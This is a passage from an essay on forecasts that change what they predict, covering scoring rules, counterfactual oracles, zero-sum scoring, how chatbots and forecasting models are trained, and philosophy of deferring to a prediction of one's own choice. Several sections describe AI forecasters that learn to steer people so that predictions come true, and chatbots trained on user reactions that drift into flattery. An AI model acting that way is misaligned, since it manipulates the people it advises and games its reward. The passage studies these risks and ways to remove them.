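These results are theoretical. The forecaster in the proofs knows how its report will affect the outcome and chooses the report that scores best given that effect. The simulations involved no people, and real responses may not be linear. Later work has done more to extend the theory than to test it.

### Taking away the reward for influence

Oesterheld and colleagues discuss several arrangements in which the forecaster gets no credit for changing the outcome. In the simplest, developers collect what people did after the last forecast, treat those outcomes as fixed, and adopt whichever forecast would have scored best on them. In the example with gradual followers, if the AI first announces 100%, 80% leave, so it next announces 80%. The following forecasts are 70%, 65% and 62.5%, and they keep approaching 60%. The end point is performatively stable, which is equivalent to self-consistent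 under a strictly proper scoring rule. But retraining may never settle, as with the scattered contrarians, and where several forecasts would come true if announced, the starting point determines which one it reaches.

*No-regret learning* uses a similar comparison. Regret is how much better the forecaster would have scored with different forecasts on the outcomes that actually occurred. In the same example, an AI that keeps announcing 100% loses 0.20 per student, while 80% would have lost 0.16 on those same students, so its total regret grows by 0.04 per student. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that average regret shrinks to zero exactly when average error does. If regret also counts how students would have behaved after the other forecasts, a no-regret learner can end up making the best-scoring false forecast instead.

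In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. If each trader has only a small stake, none can gain much by influencing the event, and the equilibrium price is close to a self-consistent forecast, meaning one that stays accurate after people react to it. Markets suit elections better than a single student's plans, because few people would trade on her plans and she could decide the outcome herself.

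Boeken and colleagues propose removing the variance from the loss and scoring only the gap between forecast and result. This takes repeated cases. If n comparable students hear the same forecast p and a share s of them leave, the score is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1),

where the second term corrects for chance variation in s. Suppose 100 students hear 100% and 80 leave. The score is about 0.038. If 100 hear 60% and 60 leave, it is about −0.002, so the honest forecast now does better. The method needs at least two comparable people for every forecast, and it treats all true forecasts as equally good. In the example with abrupt followers, it cannot separate 30% from 80%.

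A conditional forecast, such as a student's chance of passing a course if she takes it, can influence which course she takes even if it doesn't affect her chance of passing. Othman and Sandholm gave the standard example of how this can reward lying in 2010, and it is adapted here to courses. Suppose she has a 50% chance of passing one course and a 25% chance of passing another, and will take whichever looks better. An honest forecaster sends her to the first and expects a Brier loss of 0.25. A forecaster who lies only about the first, putting her chance at 20%, sends her to the second and expects a lower loss of 0.1875. The lie goes unnoticed because she never takes the first course. Boeken and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about how people use the forecasts, ordinary scoring rules cannot reliably elicit correct conditional forecasts.

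*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes making forecasters compete. Each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals. Steering the student to a more predictable course then brings no advantage, because the rivals' accuracy rises by the same amount. Lying also becomes risky. If one forecaster says 20% for the first course and a rival truthfully says 50%, a student who follows the more favourable forecast takes that course, and the liar loses to the rival by 0.09. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all options, outcomes and forecasters alike, only these zero-sum rules give this guarantee, so a developer is unlikely to arrive at it by accident.

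Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight possible actions. Networks trained to exploit their influence grew more accurate about whichever action the user chose and less accurate about the actions overall, and the user's results stopped improving. Under zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy improved and the user did better. But the proofs assume all the forecasters know the same true probabilities, and they cover only forecasts of how each option would turn out, not forecasts of which option the student will choose.

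One can also score only the forecasts that nobody read. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, and *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls one scored this way a *counterfactual oracle*. The system occasionally hides an answer from everyone, and an automatic process scores it after the event. If people read the answer, the reward is always zero. The oracle therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. When the question is what someone will choose, that prediction is the undisclosed forecast.

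The design removes the incentive to steer, but the answer can still be wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this with a small network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on read ones. Likewise, if half the students were abrupt followers, an oracle would announce that 60% would leave, and 80% would then leave.

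That may be acceptable when the forecast is a warning, which people usually hope to prove false, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes. But an automatic process must still be able to check the answer, and nobody can ask a second oracle the same question after the first answer disappears, or the first oracle may start predicting the effects of the second. A forum post, *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, adds that safety depends on how the trained model represents the imagined situation internally, which the reward alone does not determine.

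*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating the predictor from the decision about what to announce. Developers would train the predictor on a fixed body of data and never reward it for the effects of its predictions. A separate program, open to inspection, would query the predictor about what would follow each possible announcement and choose among the self-consistent ones by written criteria. If there were none, it would choose a forecast with a small gap. In the example with abrupt followers, someone would have to write down in advance whether to prefer 30% or 80%, which would at least let others challenge the choice. So far the proposal is a design with proofs, and it gives only a list of requirements for how to process the training data.

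### Steering on purpose

Some forecasts are meant to influence the outcome. American school districts use early warning systems that estimate each pupil's chance of graduating, so that staff can help those at risk. If the help works, pupils who were rightly flagged graduate, and the warnings look mistaken. Kim and Perdomo argue in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) that districts should be able to choose openly between accurate forecasting and better outcomes.

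They would first learn a model of how each person responds to each possible forecast, then pick the forecast that minimizes whatever loss the district specifies. In the example with gradual followers, minimizing squared error gives a forecast of 100%, and 80% leave. If the loss counts departures, the forecast is 0%, and 30% leave. The only forecast that would come true is 60%, and neither loss selects it. A loss that counts departures doesn't measure accuracy, so a college could be completely open about its goal while telling each student something false.

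Kim and Perdomo prove that one model of manageable size can serve many objectives, even contradictory ones, however complicated people's real responses to forecasts are. Learning this model requires data from people who received random forecasts. Even with such data, a careless analysis can fail. In their example, a high forecast raises one group's chances and lowers another's by the same amount, so a simple model that adds separate effects of group and forecast detects no effect of either and predicts 50% for everyone. Better models solve that problem, but collecting the data would mean giving students random forecasts of their own futures, which is hard to reconcile with honest advice.

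### What developers reward today

Chatbot developers instead start by training a language model to predict text, generally with the logarithmic score. That rule is strictly proper, and the text already exists, so no prediction can change it. Later stages use people's ratings and reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), developers trained a chat model to increase the predicted chance of a "Love" reaction, and it became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) found such signals too easy to exploit, partly because users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. It used them only to help rank candidate answers.

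Such rewards may teach a chatbot to give the student a forecast she will like. The chatbot gets no credit if she leaves her course a month later as predicted, so these rewards do not create the pull towards 0% or 100%. An inaccurate forecast from today's chatbots is more likely to come from flattery or ignorance than from an attempt to make her predictable.

The calculations are closer to the training of specialised forecasting models. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trains a 14-billion-parameter model with the negative Brier score as its reward, and *AlphaBet* (2026) uses the same reward in its main experiments. As evidence that the approach works, a survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), describes a model of that size that matched the accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated. Most of this training uses questions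 whose answers are already settled, so a forecast cannot affect them.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) moved the training into real time. Every evening the system issues questions about the next day, stores the model's forecasts, looks up the answers a day later and updates the model. Three open-source models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds. One sample question asks whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F, and a stored forecast cannot influence the temperature. The same loop would become a problem if the questions were about users' choices and the users saw the forecasts.

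Extreme forecasts would not prove that this had happened. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100% anyway, and treats such forecasts as a sign that the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly.

Some systems already predict individual behaviour. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) scores predictions of a user's next steps at a computer, such as switching from a cricket match to a page of charts, against what the user did. If developers showed people these predictions and then trained the system on the resulting clicks, it could be rewarded for predictions that came true because people followed them.

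Hudson lists ways a model might come to exploit its influence even if nobody trains it to. It might search for the forecast with the best expected score, or carry habits learned on historical questions into settings where its answers affect the outcome. Developers might also keep the version of a model with the best record, and so unintentionally select for steering outcomes.

The more strongly people respond to forecasts, the more easily that selection could happen. Suppose a developer wants the average losses of the honest 60% report and the best-scoring report to differ by two standard errors. If half the students are gradual followers and half ignore forecasts, the developer would need to give each forecast to about 400 students. If only a quarter are gradual followers and the rest ignore forecasts, each forecast would need about 80,000 students. A widely used chatbot could reach that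 many, though few colleges enroll them.

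## Whether one should believe an expert about one's own next choice

Even if the AI has nothing to gain from steering anyone and gives the student its best estimate, she still has to decide whether to believe it. For most forecasts from a good source, the standard answer is that she should defer.

### What deference requires

Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, imagines someone who opens a weather app and finds, to her surprise, a 30% chance that a hurricane will hit London on Thursday. If she defers to the app, she now believes that the chance is 30%. Philosophers usually write this as a rule about what she should believe beforehand:

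C(A | the expert's probability for A is n) = n.

C is her probability, which philosophers call her credence, and the vertical bar means "given that". Before she looks at the app, she should be disposed to give the hurricane a probability of 30% if the app gives 30%, and 70% if the app gives 70%. Haim Gaifman defined an expert, for a given person, as someone whose probabilities she would adopt just from learning them.

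Roussos connects the rule with calibration. If the app is calibrated, its figure is a good guide to the chance, and she should match her beliefs to the chances she knows. Real experts are not perfectly calibrated, but if she doesn't know which way they err, she can still expect to do better with their number than with her own.

A stronger principle, Reflection, extends the rule to everything the expert believes. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) argue in *Deference Done Better* that Reflection is too strict when experts are unsure of their own reliability. To adapt one of their examples, suppose she thinks a painting is equally likely to be genuine or forged. If it is genuine, the expert is 90% sure it is genuine, and if it is forged, the expert is 80% sure it is forged. If she learns that the expert is 90% sure it is genuine, she can work out that it must be. She should then be certain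 rather than 90% sure, though she would still be foolish to ignore the expert.

Under New Reflection, a popular repair of the Reflection principle, a person defers to an expert by adopting the opinions the expert would hold after learning what the expert's own opinions are. But this allows deference to experts who are reliably wrong. If an expert assigns only 20% probability to whichever of two answers is true, learning the expert's opinions still reveals the truth, and the person counts as deferring under New Reflection.

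Dorst and colleagues propose instead that she defers to an expert if, for any decision, she would rather have it made with the expert's opinions than with her own. They compare this to granting power of attorney, which she would give to the first art expert but not the second. They prove that this preference is equivalent to always expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than her own, on any reasonable measure of accuracy. She can also limit her deference to one subject, as when people trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas.

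### The assumption that the choice stays put

Dorst and colleagues compare deciding by one's own opinions with deciding by an expert's. They list the ways the world might be, give each a probability, and weight the payoffs by those probabilities. They use the same probabilities whichever opinions the person decides by. This is harmless when the expert is forecasting hurricanes, but it fails if using the expert's opinions changes what happens.

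Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, show how badly reasoning can go without this kind of independence. Someone deciding whether to turn on the oven reasons that tonight she will either eat well or go hungry, and that in both cases she saves gas by leaving it off, so she never cooks. She overlooks that whether she eats well depends on whether she turns the oven on.

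The student could make a similar mistake. Suppose she must decide whether to pay a deposit on a room for next year. Paying will leave her £300 better off if she stays on her course and £300 worse off if she leaves. She thinks the two equally likely, so she expects to gain nothing by paying. But students fall into two equally common groups, one in which 90% leave and one in which 10% leave, and the AI can tell from her records which group she is in. If it decides for her and tells her nothing, it pays the deposit only if she is in the second group, and her expected gain is £120.

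Now suppose the AI tells her its forecast, she believes it, and she decides about the deposit herself. Students who hear 90% are alarmed and get help, and only 40% leave. Students who hear 10% stop worrying about their work, and 60% leave. These students pay the deposit and lose £60 on average, so her expected loss before she hears either number is £30. She should let this AI decide about her deposit but not adopt its opinions. Dorst and colleagues' claim that "deferring opinions is deferring decisions" therefore holds only when adopting an opinion doesn't change the facts it is about.

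The simple rule runs into trouble too. If the AI's 60% were in a sealed envelope, the student should give leaving a probability of 60%, given that the envelope contains that number. When she opens it, she learns what the AI's probability is, but she also becomes someone who has heard it. The AI's records contain no such students. Taking both facts into account,

C(I leave | the undisclosed forecast is n, and I have heard it) = f(n),

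where f is the response function. For rain the second fact changes nothing, so f(n) is just n. But among students of whom half are abrupt followers, 80% leave after hearing 60%, and a student who knows this should believe 80%. She would be disagreeing with the AI's number without doubting its competence.

### Hearing a forecast and believing it

What she should believe instead depends on what changes her behavior. Hearing the forecast may be enough to change it. If she resents the 60% and works harder to prove it wrong, and her chance of leaving falls to 35% whether or not she believes the forecast, then she can believe 35% and be right.

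But perhaps the belief is what moves her. Suppose each extra point of confidence that she will leave lowers her chance of leaving by half a point, because it alarms her. If she believes 60%, her chance falls to 35%. If she corrects her belief to 35%, she is less alarmed, and her chance rises to 47.5%. The only belief that stays true once she holds it is about 43%. (The undisclosed 60% fits this pattern if, before she asked, she was only 10% confident that she would leave.)

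If an AI announced 43%, she wouldn't need to make these corrections. She could adopt the number as her own estimate and be right, which she couldn't do with the undisclosed forecast. But her reason for believing it would be stranger than her reason for believing the weather app, because the 43% is accurate only because she believes it, while the hurricane forecast is just as accurate if she ignores it.

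When several forecasts are self-consistent, even this reason does not favor one over another. In the example with abrupt followers, the student would be right to believe 80% if the AI announced 80%, and equally right to believe 30% if it announced 30%. Either way she satisfies the deference rule exactly, and both numbers are based on the same records. She ends up with one belief rather than the other because the AI picked it, not because of anything known about her.

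### When confidence makes itself true

In Leap, a case devised by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, any level of confidence matches the actual chance of success. Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of getting across equals his confidence that he will. If he is 20% confident, for example, his chance is 20%. In another of her cases, Promotion, Alice's insecure boss prefers people who lack confidence, so Alice's chance of promotion is one minus her confidence that she will get it. Konek and Levinstein add a harsher version in which the boss is certain to promote her if her confidence is below 50% and certain not to otherwise.

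| Case | Chance when confidence is x | Confidence that Konek and Levinstein count as rational |
|---|---|---|
| Leap | x | any |
| Promotion | 1 − x | 50% |
| Harsher Promotion | 100% if x is below 50%, otherwise 0% | none |

These verdicts match the self-consistent forecasts, but other answers are possible. If Bob wants accurate beliefs and can choose them, he has the same incentive as a forecaster graded on squared error. His expected error is x(1 − x), which is zero only at 0% and 100%. He should therefore make himself certain either that he will fall or that he won't, and both work equally well.

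Greaves used another case to argue that treating accuracy as a goal in this way leads to absurd beliefs. Emily can plainly see a child in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and each will come out with a probability of one minus half her confidence that the first child is there. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out, and her total expected squared error is 2.5. If she could convince herself that the first child is not there, all ten would certainly come out. She could then correctly be certain that they will, and her total squared error would be 1, all from her false belief about the first child.

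Konek and Levinstein reply that one should judge a belief by how well it fits the world, and the act of adopting it by its effects, like any other act. They borrow Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the man's list, he has shopped badly, but if it doesn't match the detective's record, the record is wrong. Beliefs are like the detective's record. They also note that one can give someone a present she wants by finding out what she would like, or by buying socks and changing what she wants with a pill. On their view, if Emily cares only about accuracy, she may have a practical reason to deceive herself, but her belief would still be irrational because she has conclusive evidence against it. Bob's belief fits the world at every level of confidence, so he may hold it at any level.

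That seems the right way to treat the student's beliefs. An AI that talks her into certainty so that its forecast comes true is in effect giving her the pill. But the account gives Bob little help in choosing among the beliefs it allows. Konek and Levinstein accept this because they think rationality identifies bad states without directing anyone to a particular good one. They also accept that in the harsher version of Promotion, Alice will be irrational whatever she believes, and they blame her circumstances for this. In reaching these verdicts, they assume that people know exactly how confident they are, which few students do.

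Leap also bears on a wider dispute about *uniqueness*, the thesis that a body of evidence permits only one rational attitude to any question. *Another argument against uniqueness* considers propositions that are guaranteed to be true if one takes a certain attitude to them. It relies on the principle that someone may hold a belief if she knows it would be true, and extends this principle to degrees of belief. If believing and disbelieving would both be correct, both are permitted. Kopec (2015), in *A Counterexample to the Uniqueness Thesis*, also rejects uniqueness. Tal and Silva, in *Knowledge-First Evidentialism and the Dilemmas of Self-Impact*, describe this as a puzzle for evidentialists, who hold that people should believe all and only what fits their evidence. There seems to be no reason to hold one self-fulfilling belief rather than another, and insufficient reason to hold any self-defeating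 belief.

A defender of uniqueness can answer that evidence governs only beliefs about matters that don't depend on the believer, so the thesis doesn't cover Leap. This makes little practical difference to the student, because whether her evidence permits both 30% and 80% or doesn't govern her belief at all, it doesn't determine which figure she should adopt.

William James thought that in such cases a person may let hope decide. In a passage reproduced in Lee's *Self-Verifying Beliefs* (1999), James imagines himself stuck in the Alps with no way out except a terrible leap. He has never tried anything like it and has no evidence that he can do it. Confidence would steady his feet. But if he thought it sinful to act on an unverified assumption, he would hesitate until he was exhausted, and fall.

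James's argument is strongest if his case is as extreme as Leap. Confidence gives a real climber only limited help. Suppose he has a 40% chance of getting across if he is sure he will fall and a 70% chance if he is sure he won't, with the chance rising steadily in between. The only estimate that is accurate once he believes it is about 57%. Being certain of success would be a mistake, but it would raise his chance by 13 points. That gain is an excellent reason to be overconfident, but it isn't evidence that he will make it.

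The climber also knows which side of the chasm he wants to be on, while the student is still working out whether leaving would be good for her. She therefore can't yet choose between 30% and 80% by asking which belief would lead to the better result.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Roussos defends deference partly because the person with the weather app knows little about hurricanes. But the student knows a good deal about herself, and some of it may not be in her records. She may know, for example, that she has applied for a bursary, that she has nearly stopped speaking to the friend who persuaded her to enrol, or that she always threatens to quit in November.

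Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks what people should do with their own reasons when an AI is more reliable than they are. On one view, *preemptionism*, the AI's answer should replace those reasons. Linda Zagzebski has defended this view about human authorities, and the main argument for it is based on track records. Suppose an AI correctly predicts whether students will leave 80% of the time, the students themselves are right 60% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The AI and the student then disagree in 44% of cases, and the AI is right in nearly three quarters of those. A student who overrides the AI in a random half of their disagreements will be right 70% of the time, instead of the 80% she would achieve by always deferring.

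On the *total evidence* view, which Lange prefers, a person treats the AI's answer as a weighty reason and adds it to her own reasons. This works better than replacing her reasoning with the AI's answer only if she can identify disagreements in which she is more likely to be right. Lange argues that replacement is especially risky with AI, because an impressive record may lead people to assume that the system has already considered everything they know. An opaque system may also give no reasons, so a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with its diagnosis is left with a conclusion she does not understand.

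Lange's working rule is to defer by default to an AI that has proved reliable, but to withhold or reconsider deference when the question lies outside the area where the AI has proved reliable, when there are signs of bias or repeated error, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when the user has reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider. Lange thinks few current systems meet the standard for default deference, though some specialised medical imaging systems come close.

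When the AI forecasts the student's own choice, the first exception applies if the AI's track record comes from students who never heard its forecasts. The last exception nearly always applies, because any student knows something about her own plans that the AI doesn't. Taken literally, the rule would then require her to reconsider every such forecast, however trivial her private information. The rule needs a threshold for how much a reason must matter before she reconsiders.

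### Halfway through deciding

Suppose the student is still deciding whether to leave. She has worked out what leaving would cost, but she is waiting to hear about the bursary and hasn't spoken to her tutor. The AI has no information about either and forecasts a 60% chance that she will leave.

If she lets the forecast replace her own reasons for expecting to stay or go, she has to use facts like the bursary when deciding what to do but ignore them when predicting what she will do. The bursary would be both a reason to stay and evidence that she will, and she can't ignore it without abandoning the decision. If the money then came through, and she decided to stay and registered for next year, it would be absurd for her still to believe that she will probably leave.

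A preemptionist can reply that an expert's authority can lapse over time. Once the student knows about the bursary, the AI is no longer better placed than she is to predict her choice, and she should ask again. That is reasonable, but someone who is deliberating learns new things all the time. She would have to keep judging whether what she has learned outweighs the AI's advantage, and replacing her own reasons with the AI's forecast was supposed to spare her that. Preemptionism suits her best before she starts deliberating, when she knows little that would set her apart from similar students.

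Adding her own information to the forecast works better, if she does it carefully. Assume for now that hearing the forecast doesn't affect her. A 60% chance of leaving means odds of three to two. If such bursaries are three times as common among students who stay as among those who leave, the news changes the odds to one to two, so she should put her chance of leaving at 33%. But the AI already counted money worries in its 60%, so raising the figure because of her debts would count them twice. Lange's suggestion of giving the AI the new information and asking for another estimate helps here, since she may not know what it has already included.

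Her intention to stay is evidence the AI lacks, but she will probably want to give it more weight than it deserves. Suppose that, at the same stage, 90% of the students who eventually stayed had meant to stay, but so had 60% of those who left. Her intention would then lower her chance of leaving only from 60% to 50%.

A forecast may also change the other evidence a person uses to predict her choice. A student who is told she has a 60% chance of leaving her course might start to find her lectures duller and think her tutor less likely to help. If she treats these impressions as independent signs that she will leave, she counts the forecast twice, once as evidence and again through its effect on her mood. Writing down her own estimate before she asks for the forecast would let her see how much her view had shifted. But even a careful estimate assumes that she can assign a probability to a choice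 while she is still making it, which some philosophers deny.

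## Whether a person can predict a choice and still make it

A student deciding whether to leave can ask both "Will I leave?" and "Should I leave?" An AI's forecast addresses only the first question. Philosophers disagree about whether she can believe an answer to that question while she is still deciding whether she should leave.

### Two questions

Hieronymi's *Prediction and Decision* (draft, April 2026) starts from a distinction between predicting and deciding that Elizabeth Anscombe and Stuart Hampshire had discussed. A tennis player may predict that she will lose a match because her opponent is better, or she may decide to lose it, perhaps to save her strength. Either way, she expects to lose. When she predicts, she uses evidence to answer whether she will lose, which she could ask about any player, but when she decides, she uses reasons for acting to answer whether *to* lose, which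 she can ask only about herself.

A person can have any amount of evidence that she will do something and still not have decided to do it. In one of Hieronymi's examples, neuroscientists put a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell her that they will make her go for a walk at lunchtime. She believes them, so she predicts that she will walk. But to walk intentionally, she must still decide to, and she will decide because of some reason to walk, such as the sunshine.

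Many philosophers, following Kant, conclude that the two questions belong to separate standpoints. On this view, while a person is deciding, she can or must ignore predictions of what she will do, and she cannot treat the outcome as certain. As White notes in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart argued in 1958 that a man who claims to predict his own actions with certainty from past experience implies that they are to some degree involuntary. If that is right, the student should ignore the AI's forecast until she has decided.

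### Whether an option can have a probability

Decision theorists have a version of this dispute, which *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) frames as whether someone can treat an action as still open to them while assigning a probability to doing it. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi say this is impossible.

Their main argument relies on measuring beliefs by bets. If a ticket pays £10 if it rains tomorrow, someone who will pay up to £6 for it is 60% confident of rain. Suppose instead that the ticket pays £10 if the student leaves her course. If she would rather leave anyway, she should pay up to £10, because she can win the money by doing what she already prefers. If she would much rather stay, the ticket is worth nothing to her. The price therefore reflects what she wants rather than how likely she thinks she is to leave.

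Levi (2007) also argues, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, that if she would pay the full £10, and betting prices measure belief, she must be certain that she will leave. Staying is then no longer a serious possibility for her, so she has nothing left to choose between. Levi therefore concludes that she should give no probability to either option. He accepts that she could have such probabilities without contradicting herself but, like Spohn, thinks they would be useless, because she will choose the option she likes best whatever probability she gave it.

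Wlodek Rabinowicz replied in 2002 that when the offer of a bet changes the chance of an event, betting prices stop measuring its probability, but the probability may still exist. Hájek gives an example in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*: he is almost sure that he will fall asleep tonight, but if a million dollars depended on it, he would lie awake worrying. He also points out that someone can be certain that she will choose sensibly without yet knowing which choice is sensible. The student is in that position, and so lacks the settled preference that Levi's argument starts from.

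Hájek thinks that banning these probabilities has absurd results. Suppose someone is choosing between jobs at two universities, and one dean raises the salary by $10,000. She will naturally think herself more likely to take that job, even while she is still deliberating, but on Levi's view she had no probability to raise. The ban also affects other beliefs. If Hájek is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and knows that his wife will worry if and only if he picks Iraq, then under the ban he cannot assign a probability to her worrying either.

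Levi's view also conflicts with deferring to the AI, because a student who defers adopts its probability for her choice, and Levi holds that she should not have one.

The betting argument does not affect the AI's probability, which comes from other students' records. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, defend a version of Levi's claim but illustrate this point with an imaginary phone assistant that uses its owner's restaurant bookings, purchases and "likes" to estimate what he will do. The owner and the assistant together have a probability for his next choice, even if he alone has none. Liu and Price use the example only to show that whether an agent can have probabilities for its own choices depends on what counts as an agent. They do not discuss what happens when the assistant tells the owner its estimate.

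James Joyce, another critic of Levi, thinks that deliberation partly consists of changing probabilities. As the student comes to see leaving as the better option, she grows more confident that she will decide to leave, and when she is certain, she has decided. But Joyce agrees that "I am likely to leave, so I should" is always bad reasoning. He also holds that a person deliberating may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do, because her decision will supply its own evidence. Liu and Price conclude that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words. Joyce and Levi both think that a person learns what she will do by weighing her reasons and does not need to study herself as an observer would.

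That seems right for a choice she can complete at once, such as signing a withdrawal form. But a forecast that she will leave at some point also covers later decisions. Even if she decides today to stay, the question will come up again after a failed exam or a lonely month. Joyce restricts his claim to actions that depend only on the present decision, and Levi accepts that people can predict choices they are not yet considering. So even on their views, she can use much of a long-range forecast. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, adds that probabilities for an unsettled choice can help with other decisions, such as whether to pay a deposit on a room.

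Joyce's warning about bad reasoning still applies. Whatever leads 60% of similar students to leave may be a reason to leave, but the percentage itself is not. If most of them left because the final year is badly taught, the bad teaching is a reason, and would be even if nobody had counted the departures.

### The happy cases

Hieronymi rejects the idea of separate standpoints. Much of the debate concerns people who predict that they will act badly, so she turns to "happy cases", in which someone predicts that she will do what she wants herself to do. A woman and her best friend may both be certain, for the same reasons, that the woman will marry her partner. Her certainty doesn't stop her from deciding to marry, and it would be unreasonable of her not to decide. A prediction can even be one of the reasons for a decision. Someone may agree to testify in court partly because she is sure that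 she will tell the truth.

Hieronymi distinguishes an outcome that is certain from one that is *impervious* to a person's efforts. Suppose someone has a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming a terminal illness, and nothing she does can change that chance. The outcome is uncertain, but she has no decision to make about whether it happens and should plan around it. By contrast, a person's marriage can be certain even though it will happen only if she decides to marry. She would be mistaken to sit back and wait for it as though it did not depend on her.

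An opponent may object that a person must see both futures as open in order to decide between them. Hieronymi agrees that a decision answers a yes-or-no question, but says that answering "yes" does not require seriously imagining "no". Someone can settle whether two times two is four without considering the possibility that it isn't. To decide, a person only needs to think that the outcome depends on her decision, and she may be certain what that decision will be.

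The opponent can also say that the woman is certain only because she has already decided. Hieronymi takes this objection more seriously. If a woman predicts her choice by going through the reasons she expects to convince her, she will probably make the choice along the way. To separate the prediction from the decision, Hieronymi considers someone whose certainty comes from testimony instead.

Suppose a woman's best friend is confident that she will adopt a child. The woman trusts her friend's judgement and admits, "Yes, I know I will." But the decision is complicated and momentous, and she doesn't yet see the reasons for adopting in the way her friend expects her to. She has confidently predicted her choice but hasn't yet made it. Hieronymi thinks the woman will trust her friend's prediction more as she comes to see those reasons. This contradicts the standpoints view, which implies that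 she would have to put the prediction aside in order to decide.

In a more fanciful case, a woman who struggles to exercise pays the neuroscientists to ensure that she decides to go for a walk every morning at 7:30. One cold morning she decides to stay on the couch, though she remains confident that they will change her mind in time. At 7:30 she thinks that she may as well go, and goes. She makes the decision without having to stop believing that she would make it.

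These cases are good evidence that someone can be certain of a choice and still make it, but they don't show that a prediction usually leaves deliberation unaffected. The woman considering adoption keeps thinking after hearing her friend's prediction, but someone else might stop thinking about the choice after hearing the same thing.

### Whether an AI can replace the friend

Hieronymi's argument does not require the prediction to come from a human. If the student trusts an AI, she can accept its forecast before she has decided, as the woman accepts her friend's. But the friend predicts the adoption because she knows which reasons the woman will find convincing. An AI that uses only grades, attendance and debts lacks this information about the student. If the student decides to stay because she discovers she loves her subject, she has no reason to think the AI understood her.

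An AI system that had discussed her plans with her for months might have more of the information the friend has, and could list the considerations it predicted would sway her. She could then compare the forecast with her own thinking. But reading the list would prompt her to weigh those considerations, so the forecast would no longer be separate from her deliberation.

A forecast of 60% also differs from the friend's confident "you will" because it leaves both options open. The student can believe it and still deliberate, even if Levi is right that people can't deliberate about something they regard as certain. But hers is not a happy case, where the prediction matches what the person would have herself do, because she hasn't yet worked out what that is.

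A person can't tell from a percentage how much of the outcome depends on her. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, shows why this matters with two cases from Berislav Marušić. One would-be marathon runner has kept only 30% of her exercise resolutions. Another always keeps hers but has only a 30% chance of getting a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. Vavova argues that the runners themselves should treat the odds differently, because keeping up the training is up to the first runner, while the lottery is a matter of chance. The first should treat her record as a sign of how hard the training will be, and prepare for it. Similarly, a smoker who knows how often people relapse can avoid trying to quit without support or during a crisis.

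Vavova also considers a woman starting out in philosophy who knows that women are more likely than men to leave the field at each stage. She seems to go against her evidence if she believes she will probably succeed, but if she accepts the odds, she will find it hard to sincerely resolve to try. If she treats the odds as a measure of difficulty, she can respond to them without giving up.

But Vavova also suggests that the first runner might be entitled to more confidence than her record supports, because the outcome is up to her. That is harder to accept when the figure comes from other people's choices, because staying was also up to many of the students in the AI's records, and 60% of the whole group left.

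### Professor Procrastinate and other unhappy cases

Professor Procrastinate, a familiar character in this debate, must decide whether to accept an invitation to write a review. He has strong reason to write it but predicts that he won't. On one approach, which White attributes to Frank Jackson, he should treat his own future conduct like any other uncertain event. Suppose a review by him is worth 10, one by a less suitable colleague is worth 6, and no review is worth 0. He should then accept only if his chance of writing it is above 60%.

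An AI with records of similar reviewers can help him decide, but he needs to know his chance of writing the review if he accepts *and has heard the forecast*. If the AI forecasts 30% and hearing this doesn't change his chance, accepting is worth only 3 on average, so he should decline. If hearing it shames him into arranging weekly deadlines, and his chance rises to 70%, accepting is worth 7 and he should accept.

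Marušić objects that someone who predicts what she should be deciding is guilty of "epistemic evasion", because she treats a matter that is up to her as though it were not. White answers with the example of someone who wants to ring her mother on Mother's Day but expects to say something cruel. She can resolve now to be kind, but expects to abandon the resolution once they are talking. She predicts this without denying that the cruelty would be her own doing. White thinks she may reasonably send an email instead.

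Other uses of self-prediction look much worse. Pierre's friend has told him an embarrassing secret. Pierre expects to reveal it eventually, so he tells it now, while it will make him popular. Similarly, a dieter who expects to break the diet orders the extra-cheese pizza. If only expected results mattered, both might be reasoning well, since each gains something from a failure that will probably happen anyway.

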